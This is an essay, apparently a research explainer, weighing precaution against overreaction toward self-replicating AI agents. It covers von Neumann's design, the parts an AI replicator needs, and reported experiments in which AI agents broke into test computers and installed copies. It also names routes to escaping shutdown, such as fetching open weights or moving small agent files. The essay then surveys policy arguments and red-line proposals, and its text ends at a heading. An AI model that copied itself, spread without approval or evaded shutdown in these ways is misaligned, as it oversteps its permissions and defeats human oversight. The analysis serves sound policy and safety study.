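# Precaution and Overreaction Toward Machines That Copy Themselves, Communicate and Act on Their Own

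## What the machines do and what precaution means

Some programs can now copy themselves between computers, exchange messages with other programs and pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. What should governments, companies and computer owners do about these programs when the harm is uncertain and the measures against it are costly?

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, estimated that small AI models may be months away from copying themselves across household devices such as smart ovens. They added that defenders would struggle to stop such a spread, since no single switch could turn off all the copies. Earlier that year Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, had shown AI models breaking into test computers and installing working copies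 there. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* includes two reactions to that result. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thought the world was close to the point where no one could shut down a rogue AI. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a far less frightening outcome in a company network with even moderate monitoring. Neither disputes the laboratory result, but they disagree about how much can be inferred from it about the world outside.

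### How a machine can copy itself

A replicator is anything that makes a working copy of itself, which can then do the same. It may be a physical machine, a computer program or an AI system. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-replication in the late 1940s and presented it in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949.

He began with the puzzle of how animals and plants produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and how their descendants have become more complicated over evolutionary time. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another machine must hold a full description of it, plus rules for assembling it. It therefore seems that each generation of machines must be simpler than its parent.

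Von Neumann's answer was an imaginary machine surrounded by an unlimited supply of simple components, such as switches, girders, contracting "muscles" and tools for joining and cutting. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of such designs, calls the machine's three working units the building unit, the copying unit and the control unit. The machine also carries a description, a long chain of components that encodes building instructions as a punched tape does. The building unit, or constructor, reads a description and assembles whatever machine the description specifies. The copying unit duplicates any description without interpreting it. The control unit switches the other two on and off.

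In one cycle, the controller starts the copier, which turns one description into two. The controller then starts the constructor, which reads one copy, using it up, and builds the machine it describes. Finally, the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases them both. If the description is of the constructor (A), copier (B) and controller (C) themselves, written φ(A+B+C), then (A+B+C) + φ(A+B+C) produces another (A+B+C) + φ(A+B+C). If the copier turns one description into three instead of two, the parent keeps one and can start again.

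Von Neumann's machine uses its description twice. It follows the description to build the offspring's body, and separately copies it, without interpreting it, to give the offspring a description of its own. The description therefore doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on without end. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways, by reading it and by duplicating it.

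According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, von Neumann considered copying alone trivial, since crystals do it, and wanted replicators that could evolve. He therefore allowed for a further unit, D, which could be any device and which the machine would build along with a copy of itself. A random change in the part of the description that covers A, B or C will usually leave the next generation sterile, but a change in the part that covers D passes to every descendant. This matters for any discussion of precaution because a replicator can carry a device that has nothing to do with copying, and that device can change over the generations.

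Von Neumann left out fuel and assumed that the right parts would always be floating within reach. A physical replicator would have to find both. The first full implementation came only in 1995, when Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published a version that exists as a pattern on a simulated grid. Its body fills 6,329 cells and its description fills 145,315.

### What a software replicator needs

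An ordinary computer already provides most of what von Neumann had to invent. It carries out the instructions in any suitable file and copies any file regardless of its contents. In von Neumann's terms, every machine the replicator might reach already has the constructor and the copier, so the replicator only has to bring the description and start it running. It is still hard to gain access to a computer and to find one that can run the replicator.

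The familiar example is the worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer without a person's help. A worm can be a very small file, but an AI replicator has to copy much more. It needs the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run the model. The weights do nothing on their own, so the replicator also needs a program that loads them and computes the model's output, a step engineers call inference. It also needs a harness, which is software that passes the model's commands to the computer and the results back to the model. A model connected to tools in this way, so that it can carry out a task over many steps, is an AI agent. Finally, the replicator needs a prompt, the written instruction that sets the agent its task. In Palisade's experiment, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and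 colleagues, 2026), the copy included all of these. The definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists much the same parts (weights, application code and the environment in which they run) and adds that the agent must install them on other machines without human supervision.

A model that copies itself needs a host computer with enough memory and processing power to run it, and a way to reach the next host, such as a stolen password or an unrepaired flaw in a website. The model's size is an obvious handicap. Cybersecurity experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic.

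There are two ways around that handicap. If the replicator uses an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, each copy can get the weights from a public site instead of from its parent, as Zhou and Freeman note. The developer of such a model cannot switch it off. The other way is to copy only the files that define the agent, without the model's weights. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, small text files of about 50 kilobytes define an agent built on OpenClaw, a popular framework for running agents. These files are millions of times smaller than a large model's weights. The copy still needs a model to run on, and if it rents one from a company, the company can cut it off only if somebody notices.

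By definition, a replicator's copies must also be able to copy themselves, and not every reported success meets that condition. Air and colleagues counted a run as successful once the new copy answered requests. They had a separate, stricter test for whether that copy could break into another computer and install a copy there. When they tested models whose weights are not public, the agent installed a different model's weights, so it hacked a computer and installed a model but did not replicate itself in the strict sense.

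### Agency comes in degrees

Agency here means the capacity to choose actions that bring about an outcome and to adjust them when circumstances change. A thermostat has a little agency. It measures only temperature and can only turn the heat on or off, but it keeps a room near 20 degrees through a cold night and a sunny morning. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat can only keep signaling for heat.

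How far a machine spreads is a poor guide to how much agency it has. A fixed worm, whose author wrote out every step beforehand, can do far more damage than a thermostat but does not have much more agency. It tries only the ways of breaking in that its author listed, and if they all fail on one computer, it will fail in the same way on others of that kind.

An AI agent is given an outcome in words and works out steps toward it. When a command produces an error, the agent can read the message and try something else. Some of the agents that Air and colleagues tested were expected to copy the weights from the machine they were on, but instead downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public library of models, without anyone suggesting it. Zhou and Freeman think AI replicators differ from older malicious software in the same way, because an AI replicator could figure out devices that its author had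 never seen. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a prototype, already built by researchers, that runs its model on the computers it has broken into to work out how to infect more. Agents still vary in how much agency they have. One that loses track of its task after an hour has less than one that keeps at it for a week, and both have less than a competent human intruder.

Agency differs from intelligence, which is skill at solving problems. A model that answers a hard mathematics question in a chat window may be highly intelligent, but without tools it can change only the text on the screen. Connecting the same weights to a command line gives the model agency without changing its intelligence. Agency also differs from consciousness, which means having experiences. The comparison of thermostat, worm and agent concerns only what each one does, so it holds whether or not any of them feels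 anything. Philosophers dispute whether agency without consciousness should concern anyone for the machine's own sake, but a computer's owner has reason to worry about an intruder whether or not it is conscious.

A system's capability, meaning what it can do when told to, also differs from its propensity, meaning what it tends to do unasked. Air and colleagues measured capability, since their prompt instructed the agent to break in and copy itself. Their result is enough to worry anyone who expects criminals to write similar prompts, but it gives much less reason to expect that an agent assigned to sort invoices will copy itself unasked.

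### The weak and the strong precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which serious possible harm can justify measures before anyone has proved the harm. The principle and its two most cited texts come from environmental policy.

The weak form of precaution appears in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. This rules out one reason for delay but little else. A government may still decline to act because the measure is too expensive, or because the threatened damage is slight and reversible. The principle also does not specify how much evidence, short of full certainty, is enough.

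In January 1998, participants in a meeting at the Wingspread Center in Racine, Wisconsin, adopted a stronger form of the principle, the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It applies to "all human endeavors" and to any activity that raises threats of harm to health or the environment. It drops the words "serious or irreversible" and the requirement that measures be cost-effective. Its largest change is to move the burden of proof to "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The signatories were reacting to what they saw as the usual practice. The complaint in a handbook text on the website of CalEPA (2016), California's environmental protection agency, is that the public has typically had to prove a substance dangerous, while the law treats products as "innocent until proven guilty". The statement asks for an open and democratic process that examines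 the full range of alternatives, including no action, so even the strong form leaves room for argument about what to do.

The two forms would lead to different rules for replicators. Under the weak form, a regulator could require companies to monitor their agents for signs of copying before any harm had been proven, as long as the monitoring was cost-effective. Under the strong form, a company that wanted to publish a model's weights would first have to show that nobody could turn the model into a replicator that could not be recalled, which would be very hard to show. It is also unclear who the "proponent" is. The developer who trained the model, the website that hosts the weights, the hobbyist who wrote the harness and the criminal who supplied the prompt all contributed to the hazard, and the criminal, who is most at fault, is the least likely to offer proof of safety.

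### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who must decide before the facts are known can err by acting on a false alarm (a warning about a hazard that turns out to be absent or minor) or by failing to act on a real hazard.

| | The hazard is real | The hazard is absent or minor |
|---|---|---|
| **People act** | They prevent some or all of the harm and pay for the measures | **False alarm:** they pay for the measures and prevent little or nothing |
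| **People do not act** | **Missed hazard:** they suffer the harm, which may be irreversible | They lose nothing |

Making one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common. A more sensitive smoke detector, for example, catches more fires but also goes off more often for burnt toast. The right sensitivity depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose a hazard is real with probability *p* and would do harm *H*, and a measure costing *C* would prevent a fraction *e* of that harm. The measure's expected benefit is *p* × *e* × *H*, and the measure is an overreaction if *C* is larger than that.

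A hypothetical example shows how an overreaction differs from a false alarm. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a $10 billion loss, and a measure that would prevent half of it has an expected saving of $100 million. Spending $60 million on the measure is reasonable, even though the alarm will prove false 98 times in 100. Spending $200 million is an overreaction, even if the hazard later turns out to be real, because nobody could have known that at the time.

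The formula has no agreed values for self-replicating machines. Estimates of *p* depend on how one interprets a handful of recent experiments, *H* could range from a nuisance to a catastrophe, and *e* is doubtful for any measure that a replicator's author can ignore.

People who would act before harm is proved put the most weight on *H*. They argue that if no one can recall a replicator, there will be no chance to correct the mistake of waiting. People who warn against overreaction put the most weight on *C*, and argue that the costs of early restrictions are real and immediate, while much of the feared harm may never happen. A third group wants measures to tighten as evidence grows. They would decide in advance which test results should trigger which restrictions, so that the precautions and their costs rise only as *p* does.

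## The case for acting before harm is proved

The argument for acting early starts from the possibility that nobody could recall a self-copying machine once it was loose. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought it to a wide public in a 2000 essay for *Wired* magazine, *Why the future doesn't need us*.

### Self-replication and the case for giving research up

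Joy was writing about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. In his view, these technologies differ from earlier weapons because their products can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". Joy also expected the new technologies to be easier to obtain. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, while the newer dangers would require only knowledge, so small groups could create them. Self-replication would then multiply whatever such a group released.

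Joy considered defenses first. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would fight dangerous replicators. Joy objected that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system can attack the body. He thought shields against robots and engineered organisms would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. That left what he called relinquishment, or limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

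Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical weapons. By his account, these weapons took enormous effort to create but were then easy for others to duplicate. The same is true of trained AI models, because a developer may spend a fortune on training, but anyone who steals or downloads the weights can copy them for almost nothing.

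Joy admitted that checking compliance would be difficult. Nuclear weapons were easier to monitor because tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure, and military nuclear work was fairly separate from commercial work. The newer technologies are commercial from the start, so inspectors would need unprecedented access to companies' buildings and networks, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. AI agents make the problem worse, because an agent that can install software on a new server for its owner has most of the skills it needs to install itself. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these technologies were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

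Joy's argument does not carry over directly to AI agents, because he thought self-replicating software was less dangerous than physical replicators. He had worked on computer networks for much of the previous 25 years and regarded replication there as a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or take down a network. He feared physical replicators, such as an engineered plague or the "gray goo" of molecular machines that nobody has yet built. Anyone who applies his argument to AI agents has to explain why self-replicating software now belongs with those threats. One reason is that hospitals and power companies depend on networks far more than they did in 2000. Another is that a self-replicating AI can solve problems in general, so it can do more than disable the machines it reaches. These are reasons to expect worse damage than Joy did, but they don't show that the damage would be catastrophic.

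### Small risks taken many times

Joy also recounts that the physicists preparing the first atomic test in 1945 worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Edward Teller, who had raised the worry, later said he could dismiss it entirely. Many people would accept a risk that small once. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, considered what happens to a society that keeps accepting such risks.

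Taleb and colleagues call the worst outcome ruin, a loss that allows no recovery. If each exposure carries probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1 percent risk, the chance of surviving 100 exposures is about 37 percent. With a risk of one in ten thousand, it falls to about the same level after 10,000 exposures. However small *p* is, survival becomes less likely as exposures accumulate. Taleb and colleagues conclude that a society cannot keep approving such risks one at a time, even if each looks reasonable alone.

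They also count the harm of permanent ruin as infinite, and any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is still infinite. No finite benefit can balance that, so comparing a measure's expected benefit with its cost no longer gives a usable answer. They therefore want the burden of proof to fall on whoever proposes an activity that risks such ruin, and they want its safety shown with near-certainty.

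On this view, a good record so far offers little reassurance, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the next round safe. Arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose developers had released 100 powerful models and none had caused lasting harm. At 95 percent confidence, that record would still be compatible with a risk of about 3 percent per release, which would leave only a one in twenty chance of releasing another hundred without lasting harm. Taleb and colleagues also think that people who distrust scientific models of a risk should be more careful, not less, because greater uncertainty makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, and a good outcome cannot make up for ruin.

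The formula assumes that *p* is constant and the exposures are independent, and replicators may fit neither assumption. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves with each release because defenders learn, the chance of surviving any number of releases never falls below about 98 percent. The danger might also depend on a single unknown fact, such as whether defenders can clear a spreading AI system from the internet. If there is a 1 percent chance that every release is ruinous and a 99 percent chance that none is, the chance of surviving a hundred releases is 99 percent, not the 37 percent the formula gives. But *p* could also rise as models become more capable. An open-weight model also stays available after its release, so the exposure continues after the next model comes out.

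### Whether a replicator could bring ruin

Taleb and colleagues restrict their principle to harm that is irreversible and systemic, meaning it spreads through a whole connected system. They would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the harm from an accident is local and well studied. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread on their own and crossbreed with wild plants until nobody can separate the two. This is a demanding rule, and they answered the argument that the World Health Organization had never found ill effects from such crops by saying that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of safety.

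Replicators meet the systemic condition fairly clearly. Taleb and colleagues believe one can judge this from how a system is connected, without estimating probabilities. A single network links most of the world's computers, and many of them run the same software, so a flaw that lets a replicator into one machine can let it into many. The nineteenth-century potato famine, which they use as an example, followed a similar pattern, with one disease spreading through a great many near-identical plants. However, most machines cannot run a large AI model, and many sit behind company defenses. In nature, barriers of this kind usually keep damage local.

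Irreversibility is harder to judge, because either a replicator's presence or the damage it does could be irreversible. Zhou and Freeman warn that copies might be hard to remove from household devices, though specialists dispute how hard. But a replicator that nobody can remove might do no more than steal electricity and computing time. Like an invasive weed, it would then be permanent and expensive but far from ruinous. To cause ruin, the copies would also have to do something from which societies could not recover, such as helping to cause a pandemic or keeping essential services down for a very long time. The experiment by Air and colleagues provides evidence about spread but little about damage on that scale.

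The ruin argument applies to replicators only if we also assume something about what future ones could do. Precaution is still relevant to present ones. Taleb and colleagues point out that there was a precautionary case against cigarettes long before there was proof of harm. They say that in such cases precaution is one consideration to balance against others, whereas in cases of ruin it is decisive.

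They are also wary of many measures taken in the name of precaution. They would rather remove the source of a danger, or put up barriers that keep failures local, than add a new intervention whose side effects may also spread. For replicators, this means separating networks and withholding passwords from agents rather than releasing a second worm to hunt down a hostile one. Joy's objection to Drexler's shield applies to that plan too. For risks that are not systemic, they expect overreaction to do more harm than good, and compare it to dangerous surgery for a benign growth.

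### Choosing by the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave another argument for a precautionary rule, one that requires neither repeated exposures nor infinite harm. It uses a decision rule called maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, maximin is too cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6 depending on circumstances, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

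Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In a 2006 paper, "A Core Precautionary Principle", Gardiner allowed it only under three conditions, which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls. Clarke (2009) quotes all three in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*. The decision makers must lack information about probabilities or have reason to discount it sharply. They must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options they reject must have outcomes that one can hardly accept. Gardiner (2004) had already argued that climate change met these conditions, because the probabilities of abrupt change were unknown, some outcomes were catastrophic, and the estimated cost of stabilizing emissions, about 2 percent of world production, was small by comparison.

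Replicators meet the condition about probabilities roughly as well as any other risk does. AI outbreaks have no long record from which to calculate their frequency, and specialists who accept the same laboratory results disagree about what would happen in a real company network.

Whether the outcomes are unacceptable depends on the replicator. Societies regularly accept risks as large as a week of network failures, but a permanent loss of control over much of the world's computing would be unacceptable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the worst outcome possible under a precaution must also be tolerable. A measure that crippled ordinary computing would not meet that condition.

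The condition about gains matters most in practice, and whether it is met depends on the proposed restriction. Few people have a legitimate use for an agent that copies itself to new machines without anyone's approval, since a company that wants more copies can approve them. A ban on such agents would therefore sacrifice little. But a criminal can also build a replicator from an open-weight model, and banning the publication of weights to prevent this would deprive many researchers and businesses of something they value highly.

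Clarke found the same difficulty in the dispute over genetically modified crops. Opponents argue that the crops are unlikely to feed the world, or that other means would do as well. They do not claim that people should care little about feeding the world. Gardiner read these arguments as being about whether the condition on gains holds, and Clarke considers that reading highly implausible. Clarke grants that Gardiner's rule avoids the contradictions of stronger principles, but thinks it covers far fewer cases than people who invoke precaution would like.

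A defender of broad restrictions could instead use Aldred's reading of the condition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. On this reading, the condition of caring little about gains is met when some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. The condition would then hold even if open-weight models were very valuable, as long as the feared harm were that bad. The argument would depend almost entirely on how bad the worst case is.

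Some philosophers doubt that any one rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies directly to Gardiner and describes a few precautionary practices in navigation that together match people's intuitions better than his rule does. A later article, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), develops versions of the precautionary principle that give the worst case extra weight without considering it alone. It bases the principle on an aversion to risk rather than to unknown probabilities. If that is right, the case for precaution against replicators could hold even if the probabilities were known.

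### What waiting is worth

Economists have an argument for delay that doesn't require giving extra weight to the worst case. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed it for decisions such as whether to build on wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Wilderness cannot be restored once it is built on, but someone who waits can still build later and may meanwhile learn what the land is worth. The value of being able to use that information is called option value, or quasi-option value in the environmental literature. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), Fisher related it to later work on business investment, where waiting also has value because the investment is irreversible and time will resolve the uncertainty about its returns.

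In a simple example, a company can release an AI model now or one period later. A harmless model earns 10 in each of two periods. The model has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, perhaps because others can turn it into a replicator, and waiting one period reveals whether it is. If the harm is irreversible, releasing a harmful model loses 200 in total. Releasing now is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the company gives up the first period's earnings but releases the model only if it proves harmless.

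If the company can recall a harmful model at a total loss of 20, releasing now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16, while waiting is still worth 9. Releasing now becomes the better choice, even though the probability of harm is the same, because the company can undo its mistake.

| | Release now | Wait and learn | Wait and learn nothing, then release | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Irreversible harm (loss of 200)** | −2 | 9 | −11 | 0 |
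| **Recallable release (loss of 20)** | 16 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Waiting has no value of its own if the company learns nothing from it. The company would give up a period's earnings and then face the same gamble. Its choice is then between releasing now and never releasing. If the harm is irreversible, never releasing is slightly better, with an expected payoff of 0 compared with −2 for releasing now. An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis therefore lists the opportunity to learn as a third requirement for waiting to have value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

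The company should delay the release if the loss would exceed 90 and waiting will reveal the truth. If waiting will teach it nothing, it should hold back only when the loss would exceed 180. When the loss is between 90 and 180, an immediate release has a positive expected value, so a simple cost-benefit analysis would favor it, but the company would do better to wait if it can learn the truth by doing so.

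Real tests are imperfect. Suppose a test during the waiting period passes every harmless model but catches only 80 percent of harmful ones. With a loss of 200, waiting is worth 9 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 = 5. If the test catches fewer than 55 percent, the company should not release the model even after it passes. The economic case for delay therefore depends on what people do with the time. They may learn a good deal if researchers try to make a model copy itself and defenders practice removing it, but very little if everyone just waits for the next model.

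The example also leaves out competitors. If another company will publish an equally capable model next month, a company that holds back loses earnings and prevents little of the harm. The OECD text points out that the costs of a policy may be irreversible as well as the harm, as when money goes into equipment with only one use. Defenders of precaution can reply that a delay is among the easier measures to reverse, though an expensive inspection system is not.

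### Proposed bans on autonomous replication

Some scientists want international rules partly because companies and countries are competing. On March 10 and 11, 2024, researchers from China and Western countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on catastrophic risks from AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* includes a red line on "autonomous replication or improvement," under which no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as signatories. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also lists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University as a participant. Yao, Hinton and Bengio have all won the Turing Award, one of the highest honors in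 computing.

The proposal is much narrower than Joy's relinquishment because it rules out one kind of system and leaves the underlying research alone. It is still hard to apply, because it covers what a system is "able to" do, and a system could cross the line without ever copying itself unasked. The agents that Air and colleagues tested copied themselves on human instructions but without step-by-step help. Whether they crossed the Beijing line depends on whether a prompt counts as approval and assistance.

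The scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That May, at a summit in Seoul, 27 nations and the European Union agreed to work on their own red lines. AI companies there also promised voluntarily not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported.

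The IDAIS scientists met again in Venice in September 2024 and turned to enforcement. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers of the most advanced systems should have to demonstrate to their national authorities that those systems will not cross red lines such as the Beijing ones. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer, as the Wingspread signatories wanted for environmental hazards. An international body could later help verify compliance, and countries could make market access depend on it. The participants also wanted national authorities to agree on emergency preparations, including a register of models, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

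A broader group issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 public figures signed it, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and, again, Hinton and Bengio. They asked governments to agree internationally on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organizers gave autonomous self-replication as one example of what such an agreement might forbid. Like the Beijing and Venice statements, the call has no legal force. By early December 2026, its deadline was less than four weeks away.

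### Which catastrophes count

Critics object that anyone can imagine a catastrophe, so a principle that forbids whatever might cause one could justify any ban. Clarke describes the version of this objection made by the philosopher Neil Manson, who compares precaution to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God's existence is unlikely, because the possible reward is so large. The standard reply is to imagine a different god, who admits to heaven only those who believe in him alone. Similarly, it is easy to imagine a ban on AI agents preventing the creation of a system that would have stopped a pandemic. This reasoning also leads to the wider complaint that precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing.

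The more careful defenders of precaution accept that imagining a harm is not enough to justify acting against it. Gardiner added a fourth condition to his rule, that the feared outcomes must be realistic. The philosopher David Resnik, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as precedents, close analogies or a coherent account of how the harm would occur. He does not ask for a probability. He also limits the response to reasonable measures, which should be effective, proportionate to the threat and worth their cost.

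Taleb and colleagues do not apply the precautionary principle to every harm that nobody has ruled out. Nobody has proved that the Loch Ness monster doesn't exist, but even a real one could harm only people at Loch Ness. They also would not apply the principle to scratching one's nose on the grounds that it could set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth. Nature has survived trillions of small disturbances, which they consider strong evidence that disturbances of this kind are safe. Self-replicating AI systems have no comparable record, and their possible harm is not confined to one place.

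These replies exclude the silliest cases, but they don't settle where a realistic threat begins. Clarke observes that Gardiner admits he made little progress toward a principled way to draw that line. For replicators, each step of the feared catastrophe can be judged separately. Worms have spread around the world, and AI agents have copied themselves between test computers, so uncontrolled spread is a realistic threat by Resnik's standard. Nobody has yet shown that an AI replicator could survive for months against determined opponents, or that it could do damage from which societies would not recover. By the tests that advocates of precaution themselves propose, the evidence already supports monitoring for self-copying and forbidding agents that copy themselves without approval. A general ban on publishing model weights would be much more burdensome, and its supporters would need a stronger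 case that replicators could survive that long and do such damage.

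## The case that overreaction does more harm

Measures against a hazard can hurt people, and the victims often never learn what hurt them. The family of a patient who dies waiting for a new drug usually blames the disease, even if the drug worked and a regulator spent two extra years testing it. People who warn of overreaction think that supporters of precaution routinely fail to count such victims. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known version of this argument in the article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and the book *Laws of Fear* (2005).

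### Risks on every side

Sunstein criticizes the strong precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk. He argues that it "leads in no direction at all", whereas opponents usually call it too strict. Regulation, inaction and any compromise between them all create risks, so a rule that requires every step to be shown safe first would forbid all of them.

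One of his examples is the insecticide DDT. It harms wildlife, so a precautionary government would ban it. But DDT also kills the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and in some countries a ban would endanger people who have no affordable substitute. A government that must prove its choice safe can therefore neither allow DDT nor ban it.

A government deciding whether to ban open-weight models would be in the same position. A criminal may turn one into a replicator if they are allowed, but a ban may cost a hospital a cheap tool for finding the security flaws a replicator would use to get in. Nobody can prove that either choice is safe, and a licensing system would carry some of both risks.

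In practice, supporters of strong precaution rarely feel paralyzed. Sunstein says this is because they notice only some of the risks. One cause is availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. After a hijacking, some travelers drive instead of flying, although driving is more dangerous. Sunstein adds that social influences and peer pressure magnify some fears, which helps explain why different cultures worry about very different risks.

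A second cause is probability neglect. When an outcome is frightening, people react to how bad it would be and hardly adjust for how likely it is. Sunstein drew on an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. For a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10, so the price rose by less than half when the probability rose 99-fold.

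These biases could distort views of replicators in either direction. Films about rogue machines make that kind of disaster easier to picture than the loss of a useful program that was never written. But no AI replicator has yet caused a catastrophe, and people also tend to underrate dangers they have never experienced. The biases Sunstein describes are a good reason to list the risks on both sides before choosing, but they don't show which side people are currently overlooking.

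### How far weaker principles escape

Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein has refuted only the strong form of the principle, which few of them need. The weak form, found in the Rio Declaration, never forbids both acting and not acting. Sunstein accepts this and distinguishes the two forms in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* (2002). But the weak form avoids contradiction only because it leaves almost every practical decision open.

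Another reply is to keep the strong burden of proof but apply it only to new activities, with the present situation as the baseline. This gives clear instructions, but it leaves out present dangers, such as diseases that a new technology might cure, which is the neglect Sunstein describes.

A better way to avoid the contradiction is to limit the principle to one kind of harm, as Taleb and colleagues do with ruin. A rule against risking ruin gives clear guidance when only one option could lead to it. Sunstein himself proposed a narrower principle in *Laws of Fear*, for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability, though he still wanted decision makers to consider costs. The contradiction returns only if every option might end in catastrophe. Some people believe this about AI in general, because they expect advanced systems to prevent pandemics or wars that might otherwise happen.

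Sunstein's argument is therefore strongest against broad restrictions, such as stopping AI research or withholding capable models from the people who defend computer networks. It is weak against a narrow ban on unapproved self-copying, because such a ban would create few dangers of its own.

### Safety through trial and error

Sunstein's argument shows only that precautions have drawbacks. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety* and argued that precautions usually make people less safe. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on Wildavsky, quotes his opening contrast between "trial and error" and "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything new until someone has shown that it will do no harm. Wildavsky objected that people mostly find out what is safe by trying things. A rule that prevents the trials also prevents the discoveries that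 would have made later trials safer.

Wildavsky called the two corresponding strategies anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means that a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them. Resilience is the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear and to recover in better shape. Because prediction is difficult, an authority that relies on anticipation will spend much of its money on dangers that never arrive. General resources such as wealth, knowledge and good communications help against nearly any danger, including those nobody predicted. Wildavsky compared resilience to the human body's ability to overcome infections that could not have been foreseen.

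Suppose experts list 100 possible hazards, three of which are real, but nobody knows which. Each real hazard would do $200 million of damage, and preventing any one of the 100 costs $10 million. Preventing them all would cost $1 billion and save only $600 million. A general emergency service that costs $100 million and halves the damage from any hazard would save $300 million, so it is the better investment.

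Now suppose that one of the three real hazards would do $100 billion of damage and that the emergency service could do nothing about it. Preventing all 100 hazards is then easily worth $1 billion, even though 97 of the measures will turn out to be useless. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky*, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large harms. Ten years before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover".

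A 1988 Cato Institute review, *Searching for Safety*, criticized Wildavsky for paying too little attention to advances such as better diagnostics and drugs. In the reviewer's opinion, this weakened Wildavsky's own objection to exhaustive testing, which delays the release of new medicines.

Trial and error works if people notice each error and can correct it before it becomes too large. Early computer worms met these conditions fairly well, since owners could clean their machines and software companies could repair the flaws. A weak AI replicator that escaped and soon died out might teach defenders more than years of forecasting, but nobody can count on the first serious replicator being weak. If defenders could not remove it, they would have no second trial in which to apply what they learned. Wildavsky's argument therefore supports experiments with replicators on isolated networks, where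 errors do little harm, much more strongly than experiments with capable ones on the internet.

### Deaths after Japan shut its reactors

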